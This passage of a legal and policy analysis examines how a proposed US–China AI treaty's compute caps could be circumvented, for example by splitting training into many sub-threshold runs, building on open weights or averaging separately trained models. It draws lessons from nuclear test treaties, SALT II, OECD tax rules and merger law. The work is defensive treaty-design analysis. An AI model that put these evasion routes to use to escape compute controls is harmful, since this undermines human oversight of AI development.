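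Nobody has to keep such a record for open models in Europe. Orrick notes that the AI Act does not require modifiers to report back to the original provider, and suggests that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. But the Act's exemptions for open models apply only if the licence lets people modify the model freely, and these extra conditions could put the exemptions at risk. A treaty would do better to place the record-keeping duty on whoever does the training.

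Even a perfect compute total can't measure what a round of training achieved. Hacker and Holweg cite evidence that very light fine-tuning can sharply change a model's behaviour, and they would combine the one-third test with a short review of what might go wrong. That would help a regulator decide who should carry out safety work, but it wouldn't help the regulator add up compute, and someone would have to judge the results of each review.

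### Does MIRI's limit apply to each round?

MIRI's fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP avoids this compounding, but the draft's ban on "any post-training run" above that limit leaves it unclear whether inspectors would add up the computation from successive rounds. The natural reading is that each round has its own limit of 10^23 FLOP.

On this reading, a developer could double the training compute of gpt-oss-120B in slightly more than 50 rounds, each just below the limit. With 1,000 H100s at the speed MIRI assumes, the rounds would take about two months. But each round would need approval from the inspectors, who could refuse once they saw the developer repeatedly returning with newer versions of the same model.

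A developer who wanted to avoid the inspectors could keep each run below 10^22 FLOP, though it would then take more than 500 runs to double the model's training compute. This would be tedious but possible, because software can save and reload the weights automatically. One could argue that such a series is a single run, and Scher and colleagues' reference to total training FLOP supports that reading. The developer would answer that the treaty limits individual runs and that it declared every run it was required to.

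One added sentence would settle this by applying the limit to the combined post-training in a model's line of descent, counted from the end of its pre-training or, for older models, from when the treaty took effect. A developer could then add at most 10^23 FLOP in total to gpt-oss-120B, whether at once or in ten rounds of 10^22.

Rounds below 10^22 are harder to count because they need no approval, so inspectors would have no record of them. Requiring developers to register every short round of fine-tuning would bring back the burden the lower threshold is meant to avoid. A workable compromise is to require a developer that applies for approval to declare all earlier rounds on the model, including the small ones. A developer that never applies could still accumulate small rounds unseen, but it would be in breach once its total passed 10^23, and inspectors who later found the logs or the intermediate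 weights could prove the breach by adding up the rounds.

The stricter wording would also make things harder for people who publish modified models. Once someone has used up the allowance, nobody else may train that version further, however harmless their purpose. Other developers could go back to an earlier version with some allowance left, provided its publisher kept it available and recorded how much had been used.

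## Clauses against circumvention in treaties, tax and competition law

Adding up every round of post-training in a model's line of descent would stop one form of structuring, but a developer may find another that the drafters didn't foresee. Drafters of older treaties and statutes had the same problem and wrote two kinds of clause to deal with it. A counting clause specifies which pieces to add together, based on seconds, distance or days. A purpose clause forbids arrangements that are meant to get around a limit or that have that effect, and someone has to decide which arrangements those are.

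### Adding up explosions, missiles and months

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT). Both had experimented with nuclear explosives for civil engineering, where a project such as a canal may need several charges in a row. Applying the limit to the combined energy of the charges would have ruled out large projects. But with no rule for such a series, a party could have hidden one big explosion among several small ones.

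The two governments dealt with this in a second treaty, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1976, text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). It limits a single peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons and a "group explosion" to 1,500. Explosions form a group if each follows the last within five seconds and if straight lines of at most 40 kilometres can connect all the sites. These limits apply to each interval and each connecting line rather than to the whole group, so ten explosions of 150 kilotons could stretch over 360 kilometres and 45 seconds and still count as one group.

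The numbers are based on what instruments could measure. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* explains that distant seismometers can't reliably separate the yields of explosions so close together. A group above 150 kilotons was therefore lawful only if observers on the site could measure each explosion. Larger groups also faced more checks, because they could more easily hide an undeclared charge. The 1976 version let observers set up their own network of seismometers for groups above 500 kilotons. By the time the treaty entered into force in 1990, the parties had lowered that threshold to 150 kilotons.

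A party could escape the definition of a group by waiting six seconds between explosions, but it would gain little. Distant instruments could then measure each explosion separately, and each would still have to stay below 150 kilotons. The two governments feared a single large blast, and ten explosions of 150 kilotons don't test a 1,500-kiloton bomb. Training is different, because ten successive stages produce a model with ten times the compute of one stage. A compute treaty could copy the chain but link training stages by the saved weights passed between them, instead of by time and distance.

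The treaty also forbids any explosion without a peaceful application, but the negotiators didn't rely on this test of purpose. According to the U.S. Department of State, they chose the same 150-kiloton limit as for weapon tests because nobody had found a way to distinguish a peaceful device from a weapon. Every underground explosion outside the weapon test sites came under the second treaty, so a party couldn't avoid both limits by relabeling an explosion. MIRI's draft takes the same approach by treating all further training of older models as post-training.

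A commission of the two governments handled questions about compliance, including "situations which may be considered ambiguous". It could consult but not overrule either of them, and it never had to settle a hard case about groups. The group rule is well drafted but has almost no record of use, because the last American peaceful explosion was in 1973 and the last Soviet one in 1988, two years before the treaty entered into force.

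SALT II, the 1979 treaty between the same two countries on long-range nuclear weapons, had to deal with the opposite of splitting, which is packing many weapons into one counted unit. It set a combined ceiling of 1,320 on missile launchers with multiple warheads and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Each bomber counted as one, however many cruise missiles it carried. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) describes American interest in converting wide-bodied transport aircraft, which could carry far more than a B-52 bomber. The Soviet Union wanted every 20 cruise missiles to count as one unit, so that an aircraft with 60 would count as three, while the United States wanted the number per unit to be 35.

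They settled on an average of 28 cruise missiles per bomber. A country that used its full allowance of 1,200 missile launchers had room for 120 such bombers, which could carry up to 3,360 cruise missiles if enough of them were large aircraft. The Soviet figure would have allowed 2,400. The figure of 28 was roughly halfway between two negotiating positions and had no technical basis. A compute treaty that converts distillation or merged models into an equivalent amount of training would probably set its conversion rates in much the same way.

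Tax law has the closest counterpart to a rule for successive training runs. Under many tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign builder's profits only if the building site lasts more than 12 months. A builder with a 22-month project can therefore give half the work to a subsidiary, so that each company works for 11 months and neither owes tax there.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that writes model tax rules, addressed this in Article 14 of a 2017 convention. The United Kingdom reproduced the text in an order, *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures to Prevent Base Erosion* (2018). In the preamble, governments recognise that they lose substantial revenue to "aggressive international tax planning". The convention does not change the wording of older treaties. It applies alongside them and modifies how they work, according to the explanatory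 statement on the Dutch Senate's website (Eerste Kamer, 2017). Governments therefore did not have to renegotiate each treaty.

Article 14 covers closely related companies that do connected work at the same site. If they work there during different periods, each longer than 30 days, "these different periods of time shall be added" to the first company's time, according to the text reproduced by Tax Management India. Companies are closely related if one controls the other or the same people control both. A holding of more than half is enough by itself. Selling down to 49% gets around the American affiliates rule, but it doesn't get around this definition because control counts too.

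| Who works on the 22-month project | Months counted for the first company | Over 12 months? |
|---|---|---|
| One company throughout | 22 | Yes |
| The company for 11 months, then its subsidiary for 11 | 22 | Yes |
| The company for 11 months, then an unrelated contractor for 11 | 11 | No |
| The company for 11 months, then 11 subsidiaries for 30 days each | 11 | No |

The last arrangement is legal under Article 14 but awkward, because the owner has to set up and staff eleven companies for a month each. Saving a model and resuming its training is far easier than changing building crews, so an exemption for small pieces is riskier in a compute treaty.

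The tax authority of the country where the site is applies Article 14, and the company can appeal to that country's courts. But the convention lets governments opt out of the article, and many did, including the United Kingdom and probably a majority of the first signatories. The clause changes a bilateral treaty only if both partners accept it. If 40% of countries accepted it and their choices were unrelated, it would apply to only 16% of country pairs.

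This was a smaller setback for the idea than it seems, because the OECD had offered the automatic rule mainly to countries that lacked a purpose clause or wanted to deal with split contracts expressly. Most signatories already had a purpose clause from the same convention, and they could not simply opt out of it.

### The principal purpose test

Article 7 of the convention contains the principal purpose test, which denies a treaty benefit, such as a lower tax rate, if it is "reasonable to conclude" that obtaining the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement. The taxpayer keeps the benefit if it can establish that granting it would fit the object and purpose of the relevant treaty provisions.

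The two steps put different burdens on the two sides. The tax authority needs to reach a reasonable conclusion from the facts, but it doesn't have to prove what anybody was thinking, as a prosecutor does for the crime of structuring. A second motive doesn't protect the taxpayer, because it is enough that the benefit was one of the principal purposes. A developer that trained a model in seven stages, partly to test it between stages and partly to stay under a cap, would fail this part of the test.

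The second step protects people who use a rule as its drafters intended. A company that builds a factory in a country partly because of a favourable tax treaty can argue that the treaty exists to attract such investment. Similarly, a developer that stops training just under MIRI's cap could argue that the cap exists to keep models small. Without this exception, a purpose clause would put anyone who deliberately complied at risk.

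The OECD's commentary applies the purpose test to the 22-month project. In its example, a company wins a contract to build a power plant and divides it into two 11-month contracts, one for itself and one for a newly created subsidiary. The commentary concludes that, unless other facts explain the division, the tax authority can refuse the benefit, because the 12-month limit would otherwise be meaningless. Article 14 leads to the same result by adding the two 11-month periods together. The purpose test can also cover the eleven subsidiaries that Article 14 does not, but in ordinary cases the tax authority can use Article 14 without having to argue about motives.

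National tax authorities apply the test first, and national courts review their decisions. The same words can therefore mean different things in two countries, and a company that both countries want to tax has to rely on the two authorities to agree. Governments put the test into a very large number of treaties within a few years, but courts have decided few cases on it. This shows that governments will accept a purpose clause when the penalty is a lost tax benefit and their own courts make the final decision. It is weak evidence that they would accept one applied by an international body that could stop a national AI project.

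### Article XII of SALT II

SALT II had a general clause against circumvention as well as counting rules. In Article XII of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (The American Presidency Project), each party undertakes "not to circumvent the provisions of this Treaty", whether "through any other state or states" or "in any other manner". The treaty doesn't define circumvention, and neither government would let the other decide what the clause meant.

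The wording came out of a dispute about America's allies. If the United States could not deploy a weapon, it might give the weapon or its designs to a NATO country that the treaty didn't bind. The Soviet Union worried most about long-range cruise missiles in Western Europe. The *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975) listed one article on circumvention and a separate one on transfers.

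In September 1977, according to Huisken, Soviet negotiators insisted on precise language against transferring the technology to other countries. That December, US Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured NATO ministers that the United States had made no such commitment. In April 1978, the Soviet side tentatively dropped its demand for a specific ban in exchange for the general clause.

The compromise let both governments keep their own interpretation. *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979), a paper published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, shortly before the treaty was signed, reports that the Soviet Union took the clause to forbid transfers of cruise missiles or their technology in any form. The United States insisted that it did not. Paul Nitze, a former American negotiator who had become a leading critic of the treaty, thought the clause appeared to ban significant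 transfers of the weapons but found its effect on components and technology unclear.

Any disagreement would have gone to the Standing Consultative Commission, in which the two governments sat as equals. The commission could consider a complaint but could not rule on it if they disagreed. In 1980 the United States agreed to sell Britain Trident missiles, a submarine-launched type that counted under the treaty when the Americans deployed it. A sale like that looks like circumvention through another state on the broad Soviet view, but it was ordinary cooperation with an ally on the American view.

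The treaty never entered into force. The United States didn't ratify it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a summary from the reference site Atomic Archive. Both governments still said they would observe it as long as the other did. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union in 1984 and 1985 of breaking this commitment, but kept to the limits until he abandoned them in 1986.

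Reagan's main accusations concerned specific provisions, such as the rule that allowed each side only one new type of intercontinental missile, rather than Article XII, the general clause against circumvention. A government that wants to persuade allies and its own legislature of a breach can be expected to point to a missile it can count before it argues about the meaning of "circumvent". The clause may have discouraged some transfers, but there would be no record of transfers that never happened. Its clearest achievement was to let the negotiators finish the treaty without settling the question of transfers.

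A compute treaty between the United States and China would raise the same question if one of them helped an ally outside the treaty train a model above the cap. The phrase "through any other state or states" would be useful in that case, but only if the treaty also specified what kinds of help it covers, such as chips, staff, money or partly trained weights.

### Platforms and mergers below a threshold

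Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, a company is presumed to be a "gatekeeper", with special duties, if it is big enough and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Article 13 forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around these thresholds. If a company does so anyway, the European Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper.

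The Commission decides, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU courts. The clause doesn't seem to have been the basis for any designation so far, but a 2023 dispute with Apple shows that the Commission can act without it. Apple argued that it ran five separate app stores, one for each kind of device, and that only the iPhone's was large enough to count. It made a similar argument about its Safari browser. The Commission found that the stores served the same purpose for users and developers on every device, and counted them as one service. It only had to decide what a single service was, without showing that Apple had divided anything to avoid the law. A compute treaty similarly has to define a single training effort.

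The Commission can also designate a service that does not meet the numerical thresholds. It designated the iPad's operating system in 2024 after finding that the number of business users exceeded its threshold elevenfold and the number of ordinary users was close to its own. Because of this power, a company gains less by staying just below a threshold, and the wording of Article 13 matters less than it would in a treaty that relied only on numerical thresholds.

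American merger law has a shorter clause and a better record of using it. Companies must notify the government and wait before completing a merger above a certain value, recently around $130 million. A counting clause covers the simplest way of splitting a purchase by generally requiring a buyer to add together assets it acquires from the same seller in several deals within 180 days. The broader clause against avoidance is section 801.90 of the federal merger rules, under which any transaction or device "for the purpose of avoiding" the notification duty "shall be disregarded" and the duty depends on "the substance of the transaction".

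The US government used this clause against Canon and Toshiba. In 2016 Toshiba needed money quickly and agreed to sell its medical equipment business to Canon for about $6.1 billion. Waiting for competition authorities would have delayed the payment, so the companies had a new third company buy the voting shares for about $900, while Canon paid the $6.1 billion mainly for an option to acquire them later. On paper Canon had not yet bought the business, so it had nothing to notify. The government called the third company a device for avoidance, and in 2019 Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each to settle.

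The purpose clause exposed this arrangement, because a $900 price for control of a $6.1 billion business is hard to explain except as a way around the rules. Adding up the values of separate purchases would not have exposed it, since there was no series of small purchases. A developer could try something similar by leaving a partly trained model with a nominally independent company and keeping an option to take it back. A rule that counted compute by owner might miss this, but a rule that counted all the compute used to train the same weights would catch it.

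The penalty was less than 0.1% of the price, and Toshiba got its money on time. A company in the same position might well choose to pay the penalty. The case also ended in a settlement, so no judge ruled on the government's account of the deal's purpose. The European Commission fined Canon €28 million for the same deal. It treated the two steps as a single acquisition, so it did not need a separate clause on avoidance.

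Unlike the American law on cash deposits, these clauses on taxes, platforms and mergers first apply the ordinary rule to the whole, as if it had not been split. A company whose arrangement fails pays the normal tax or takes on the normal duties, plus any fine. A compute treaty could likewise add the pieces together and stop further training once the sum reached the cap, reserving sanctions for developers who continued or lied. A mistake about someone's purpose does less damage under this approach, because the first consequence is the ordinary rule rather than a penalty. The approach works only if inspectors notice the split before training is finished, since adding up the pieces afterwards doesn't remove the model.

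### When the treaty has no such clause

If a treaty has no clause against circumvention, a state that splits its work to stay below the treaty's limits still has some duties under general international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the two main ones. Article 26 requires parties to perform a treaty "in good faith". Article 31 requires them to interpret it in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's "object and purpose". China is a party to the convention. The United States is not, but it accepts much of it as customary law.

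In a 1997 case about a dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that good faith obliges parties to apply a treaty reasonably, so that its purpose can be realised. But in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, it had held that good faith does not by itself create new obligations. A complainant therefore has to start from words in the treaty and argue that they cover the conduct.

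That could help with an undefined word such as "run" in MIRI's draft. A complainant could say that the cap would have no purpose if every restart began a new run, so a series of linked stages must count as one run. This argument is strong, but it is much weaker against a state that downloads foreign weights or uses its compute for inference, because no word in a ban on training plainly covers either. The complainant also needs a tribunal to hear the argument, and the International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

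Courts are often reluctant to add what drafters left out. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on an American-owned oil company that had moved its shares to a Luxembourg company before a sale, avoiding Canadian tax on a gain of more than C$380 million. The tax treaty then in force had no principal purpose test, so Canada relied on a general rule against abuse in its own tax law. It lost by six votes to three. The majority thought that Canada had known about such companies when it negotiated the treaty and could have negotiated a clause against them. A state accused of structuring its computing work to stay below an AI treaty's limits could make the same argument. Its case would be stronger if the other side had known about such loopholes before signing, for example from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*.

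Trade law goes further than general international law. Under Article XXIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country can complain about a measure "whether or not it conflicts" with the agreement, if the measure takes away a benefit the country could reasonably have expected. In the 1960s the European Community promised to charge no duty on imported oilseeds, but it later subsidised its own producers so heavily that the promise lost much of its value. The United States complained, and in 1990 a panel agreed that the subsidies had impaired the promised benefit.

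The test is the measure's effect on the bargain, so the complainant doesn't have to prove a bad motive. But it must show that it could not reasonably have foreseen the measure when it negotiated, and trade panels have treated the remedy as exceptional. In 1998, a panel that rejected an American complaint about Japan's market for photographic film counted only eight earlier cases, over nearly 50 years, that had examined such a claim in substance. In three of them, the member countries adopted a ruling for the complainant. No such claim appears to have succeeded since the World Trade Organization replaced the old GATT system in 1995.

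A success rate of three in eight is not bad, but the cases are few and governments presumably brought only their strongest. The requirement of surprise would be especially hard to meet for compute, because researchers have already published most of the ways to divide a training run. Even a successful complainant can't make the other country withdraw the measure. The two sides have to find a "mutually satisfactory adjustment", usually another trade concession of similar value. That makes sense for oilseeds, where a lower tariff on another product can make up for lost sales, but it is hard to think of a concession that would make up for a rival training a model that the treaty was meant to prevent.

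## Whether anti-circumvention clauses bring back discretionary judgment

The drafters of a compute treaty would choose a numerical cap partly so that nobody had to trust anyone's judgment. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for such caps, which avoid disputes about how to read vaguer language. A clause against circumvention seems to bring those disputes back. The purpose clauses that governments have enforced, in tax and merger law, relied on courts, which a compute treaty probably wouldn't have.

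### Rules and standards

Lawyers discuss this problem as a choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes them by timing: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a driver learns exactly what it required only when a court decides the case.

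Rules usually take more work to write, since someone has to settle the details in advance. Standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding what to do and for the adjudicator who judges them later. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often a situation will arise. A common situation is worth settling in advance, but for one that may never arise, waiting can be less work.

A provision's precision is separate from whether it is a rule, as Kaplow (2012) also stresses in *General Characteristics of Rules*. An aggregation rule with twenty clauses on merging, distillation and synthetic data is still a rule if the drafters finish it before anyone trains a model. Adding detail to stop structuring therefore doesn't by itself give anyone discretion.

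A numerical limit can also leave part of its meaning to be decided later. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, lists objectivity among the advantages of compute, but notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. Scher and colleagues settle one measurement question in their definition of FLOP. Developers must count the operations in the number format they used or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so they can't lower the total by switching formats. But their draft doesn't say when one run ends and another begins, so someone will have to decide that later.

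### The objection

An anti-circumvention clause is meant to cover arrangements that its drafters did not foresee and so could not write into the counting rule. Someone therefore has to decide afterwards whether a developer meant to avoid the cap, or whether separate pieces of work belong together. A court can decide this within a country, but no court has automatic jurisdiction over disputes between states, so the decision becomes a political one, made by a council of governments or by each government separately.

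Under the clause, sanctions that were meant to apply whenever computing exceeded a numerical limit now depend on a vote. A powerful state can block the vote or offer something in exchange for a favourable one, but a weak state usually can't. The clause also makes the limit less useful to states that obey it. A state whose developer stops at 9 × 10^23 FLOP under a cap of 10^24 can no longer be sure that it has complied. Nvidia similarly couldn't rely on the published chip limits once officials could restrict a compliant chip by sending a letter.

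Most of this is hard to dispute, but letting a political body decide may not stop the consequence from being automatic. That depends on what happens while its members disagree, and the treaty's drafters can choose whether training stops or continues in the meantime.

### Three cases under two texts

Suppose one treaty uses a pure count: no actor may put more than 10^24 FLOP into a model in total across all its training runs. Another treaty caps each run at 10^24 FLOP and adds a purpose clause, which forbids any training arrangement if one of its principal purposes is to avoid the cap.

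| Case | Pure count | Purpose clause |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory trains a model in five runs of 8 × 10^23 FLOP | Over the cap during the second run | Depends on why the laboratory divided the work |
| A firm adds 9 × 10^23 FLOP to gpt-oss-120B, which a company in another state published | Lawful if the firm and the publisher are separate actors, banned if they are one | Depends on why the firm started from that model |
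| Ten firms with a common investor each train a part with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and one of them later merges the parts | Lawful if they are ten actors, banned at the merger if they are one | Depends on whether the firms planned the merger to avoid the cap |

The count works best for the single laboratory. Inspectors can establish that each run started from the weights the previous one produced, and why the laboratory stopped between runs makes no difference. Under the purpose clause, the laboratory would say that it stopped to test the model or replace faulty chips. Developers do stop for those reasons, so inspectors would have to decide which reason mattered. That would take longer and give the laboratory a defence it doesn't have under the count.

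The compute attributed to a firm that uses an open model depends on who counts as the actor. The firm itself has used 9 × 10^23 FLOP. If it is really a branch of the company that published the model, the total is 5.9 × 10^24. A shared owner might settle the question, but the two companies could also cooperate through a research contract or early access to the weights, and inspectors would have to decide how much cooperation makes them one actor. The purpose clause is more awkward to apply, because almost everyone who builds on open weights does so to save compute, and a cap is just one reason to save it. If the publisher's government had encouraged the release to help an ally, inspectors would have to make a finding about that government's motives.

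Whether the ten firms exceed the cap depends on whether they count as one "actor". Together they put 9 × 10^24 FLOP into the merged model, nine times the cap, but each stays within its own allowance. Large funds routinely hold shares in competing companies, so a common investor is weak evidence that the firms are one actor. A fixed ownership percentage would settle the question in advance, but the investor could stay just below it. A test of control would require someone to judge whether the investor controls the firms.

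A pure compute count therefore also needs judgment if it counts by actor. Drafters can avoid much of this judgment by counting all the compute in a model's line of descent, whoever did the work. The ten firms' merged model would then exceed the cap regardless of who owns the firms. So would every modified version of gpt-oss-120B, including harmless ones, unless the treaty has a separate allowance for post-training, like MIRI's. Inspectors can apply such an allowance without asking who the firm is.

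Even then, the firms could merge the parts before inspectors noticed, because averaging ten sets of weights takes very little compute. MIRI's draft may not cover the merger. It defines a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search or learning methods, and simple averaging arguably involves neither search nor learning. If so, the firms could make a banned model from ten lawful runs, because the merger wouldn't count as a run.

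To act before the merger, inspectors would have to decide that the ten firms were working on a joint project. Technical evidence would help more than share registers. Models that a developer intends to average normally need a common starting checkpoint, which a count by descent would reveal. Models that will become parts of a mixture of experts need compatible designs and perhaps a deliberate division of the training data. But firms that copy the same popular open design will also produce compatible models, so somebody would still have to weigh the evidence.

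### How far drafters can confine the judgment

A purpose clause requires judgment in only a few cases, as its defenders can point out, because most computing work is far too small to produce a banned model and a run of 10^25 FLOP is a violation on any reading. But those few cases are the ones the cap exists for, and they may not look close to the limit. A developer that divides the 6 × 10^24 FLOP needed for the example model with 100 billion parameters into 600 equal stages keeps each stage at 10^22, a hundredth of the cap. Inspectors can't compare the total with the cap until they have decided which stages belong together.

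#### Tests of effect

Drafters could base an anti-circumvention clause on what an arrangement achieved rather than why someone chose it. An effects test suits a compute cap because a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP is equally dangerous whether its developer divided the work to avoid the cap or to replace broken chips.

MIRI's rule on chip clusters mixes a purpose test with an effect test. Parties may not reassign chips "to evade" registration or to cause a group of chips to fall outside the definition of a covered cluster. Suppose a university with 24 H100s sells ten of them to another university. Neither then has more than 16, so both groups fall below the registration limit. The sale breaks the rule under an effect test, but probably not under a purpose test. The draft largely avoids the question by requiring approval from the treaty's technical body before any transfer of AI chips.

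An arrangement's effect is easy to measure when it means the compute used to produce a set of weights, but then the test is just a count of compute. For other arrangements, inspectors need something to compare the result with. They could ask whether a distilled model is as capable as one trained from scratch above the cap, but they would have to choose the tests and decide how close is close enough. That would bring back the judgment about capabilities that a compute limit was supposed to replace. They also couldn't run the tests until the distilled model had been trained.

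#### A lower limit

Drafters could also accept some structuring and set the cap low enough to allow for it. If they think that 5 × 10^24 FLOP is dangerous and that evasion can multiply a developer's compute by five, they can set the cap at 10^24 FLOP without having to judge anyone's motives.

Lowering the cap to allow for evasion works only if the gain from evasion is limited. Distillation that saves 60% of the compute makes each FLOP worth 2.5 times as much, and a lower cap can allow for that. But if each successive run is counted from zero, a developer can keep gaining by adding runs. Cutting the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP means only that the developer needs ten times as many runs, so a lower cap can't replace a rule that adds successive runs together.

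Algorithmic progress also shrinks the margin. At the threefold yearly rate, a fivefold margin lasts about a year and a half. MIRI roughly imagined one to two years passing before its agreement took effect, long enough for progress at that rate to use up a threefold to ninefold margin. Drafters can't count the same margin as protection against both better algorithms and structuring.

A lower cap has other drawbacks. MIRI grants that setting the threshold too low would give up a great deal of value, and that a training run on 1,000 chips is much harder to notice than one on 100,000. A lower cap would also restrict laboratories with no interest in evasion because others could evade a higher one.

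### Presumptions, advance rulings and safe harbours

Drafters can also decide who loses when the evidence is unclear by including a presumption, which treats something as true until someone disproves it. For example, a treaty could presume that companies with a common controlling owner and compatible models are running one project unless they show that they work independently.

In *The substantive canons of tax law*, Choi proposes turning the anti-abuse doctrines of American tax law into presumptions about how to read a statute, which the statute's text or purpose can rebut. Judges have traditionally weighed many facts about the taxpayer's case and ignored the tax statute in question, but some consider the statute anyway, which makes the results inconsistent. Some scholars also dismiss the doctrines as inventions with no basis in the text. Under a compute treaty that used such presumptions,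 a firm that added 5 × 10^22 FLOP to an open model could rebut a presumption of circumvention by pointing to the treaty's allowance for post-training, and nobody would have to investigate the firm's motives.

Presumptions matter even more when the deciders can't agree. If a council of the United States and China must find that ten Chinese firms are one project, China can block the finding. If the treaty instead presumes that they are one project until the council agrees otherwise, a Chinese veto only leaves the presumption in place. But the United States could use its own veto to keep ten independent Chinese firms grouped together. If they had to share one allowance of 10^24 FLOP, each would get a tenth of what it was entitled to. To prove their independence, the firms might also have to show their contracts and research plans to a rival government.

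Under MIRI's draft, development that exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, and the clause provides no way to rebut this. Inspectors therefore needn't prove what a developer intended. But this presumption applies only once the limits have been broken. A developer that has divided its work will deny breaking them, so somebody must first decide whether the pieces make up one run.

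Developers could reduce the uncertainty by asking for a ruling before they train. The US Internal Revenue Service already gives taxpayers advance rulings on how it will treat a planned transaction, and it generally stands by them if the taxpayer described the facts accurately. An advance ruling still involves judgment, but the developer learns the result before it pays for training and before the model exists.

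MIRI's approval band works in much the same way, except that the technical body can still pause a run after approving it. The body also approves in advance a set of small changes the developer may make during training. To deal with structuring, drafters could require each application to describe any later run the developer plans to start from the resulting model. A developer that trained a planned second stage without declaring it would have given false information, which is easier to prove than an intention to circumvent.

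A safe harbour is a category of conduct that is lawful whatever its purpose. It protects people who would otherwise worry about a broad clause, such as a university group that trains a small model in several stages. But people can also divide their work to fit each part within a safe harbour. The protection should therefore depend on the total computing work added to a model, rather than the amount added in each round of training.

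MIRI's draft lets the technical body create exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Some of these activities may exceed the 10^24 cap under supervision, while others are presumed approved if they stay below it. For these exceptions, the draft replaces a fixed number with the judgment of the Director-General, who heads the technical body and decides which activities are safe. An exception defined by use is also easier to exploit than one defined by size, because a large model trained to read medical records might be good at many other things, and a developer could describe a general model as a medical one.

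### Changing the number for everyone

Officials who find a new form of structuring could change the treaty's numerical limits or definitions instead of acting against the first developer to use it. They would still have to judge what to change, but the new text would apply to every party from a known date. In Kaplow's terms, they would be making a new rule instead of applying a standard. A state couldn't complain that inspectors had singled it out for conduct that was lawful when it happened.

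A rule that applies equally to every country can still hide a political choice. If only one country's laboratories merge separately trained models, a new rate for converting merged models into training compute is aimed at that country. Each revision also comes too late to cover the model that prompted it, so the first developer to use a new method keeps the result. Revisions therefore work only if inspectors notice each new method while its gains are still small.

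In MIRI's draft, the Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. A developer could wait for the change to lapse if its government intended to veto it.

This emergency power covers the training thresholds, the size of registered chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. The Director-General can only propose changes to other technical definitions. If a laboratory divided its training into five runs, the Director-General could lower the cap for every developer, but could not declare that five linked runs count as one. That seems the wrong way round, because redefining a run would affect only developers who train in linked stages.

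### Weisbach's argument for a general standard

*Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), by David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, challenges the common defense of detailed rules as more certain than standards. Weisbach argued that rules become complicated because they have to cover unusual transactions as well as ordinary ones. Drafters can't ignore a rare transaction that offers a way to avoid tax, because more taxpayers will start using it. The provision they write to stop it has gaps of its own, which they then have to fill. A general standard against abuse breaks this cycle by letting drafters write simple rules for common transactions and leave unusual ones to the standard.

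The argument applies well to compute. Stopping and restarting training is common, so a treaty should settle in advance how to count it. Few developers would publish their own synthetic data for a day just to have it treated as public, so drafters could exempt public data in a single sentence and leave sham publication to a general anti-circumvention clause. Without that clause, they would have to define when data become public, who may publish them and how long they must stay available.

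Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, also wants Congress to adopt a general anti-abuse rule. He notes that the US tax code has more than a million words and the regulations add over four million. He accepts the usual explanation for this length, which is that many provisions aim to influence behaviour rather than raise revenue. A general clause would do little to shorten those provisions.

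The American record gives Weisbach's argument only limited support. Courts have used doctrines against abusive tax planning for generations, the Treasury issued a general anti-abuse regulation for partnerships in the 1990s, and Congress put a related doctrine into the tax code in 2010, yet the code is still enormous. These standards may have been too weak or too narrow for drafters to rely on, or legislators may keep writing detailed rules even when a standard is available.

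Critics also complain that nobody can predict how judges will apply such a broad test. *Corporate Shams*, an empirical study in the New York University Law Review, argues that more than a century of court opinions together show where lawful planning turns into abuse. If so, a standard can become more like a rule as decisions accumulate. A compute treaty couldn't wait a century, though, and it might produce only a few dozen cases before training methods changed. Publishing each decision and advance ruling, with trade secrets removed, would at least begin to build a similar record.

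Others object to who writes the standard. *Dodging the Taxman* (Jellum 2015) argues that the Treasury's partnership regulation is unconstitutional. Whether or not that is right under American law, the same concern applies to treaties. The general clause should be in the text that governments ratify, because if the technical body wrote it after the treaty took effect, a state accused under it could say that it had never agreed to the obligation.

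Weisbach was writing about a country whose courts can overrule the tax authority and whose taxpayers can't veto the judgment. Without such courts, a standard is harder to use, and drafters have more reason to write detailed rules. A general clause could still apply to arrangements those rules don't cover, particularly if the first consequence is a pause in training rather than a sanction, while someone examines the arrangement.

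### Who decides under MIRI's agreement

The same two governments appear at almost every point where MIRI's draft requires a decision, but their disagreements have very different effects.

| Decision | Who makes it | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may begin | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, in writing | Training doesn't begin |
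| Whether to create an exception for a type of use | The technical body, subject to veto | No exception |
| Whether to pause an approved run | The technical body, subject to veto | Training continues |
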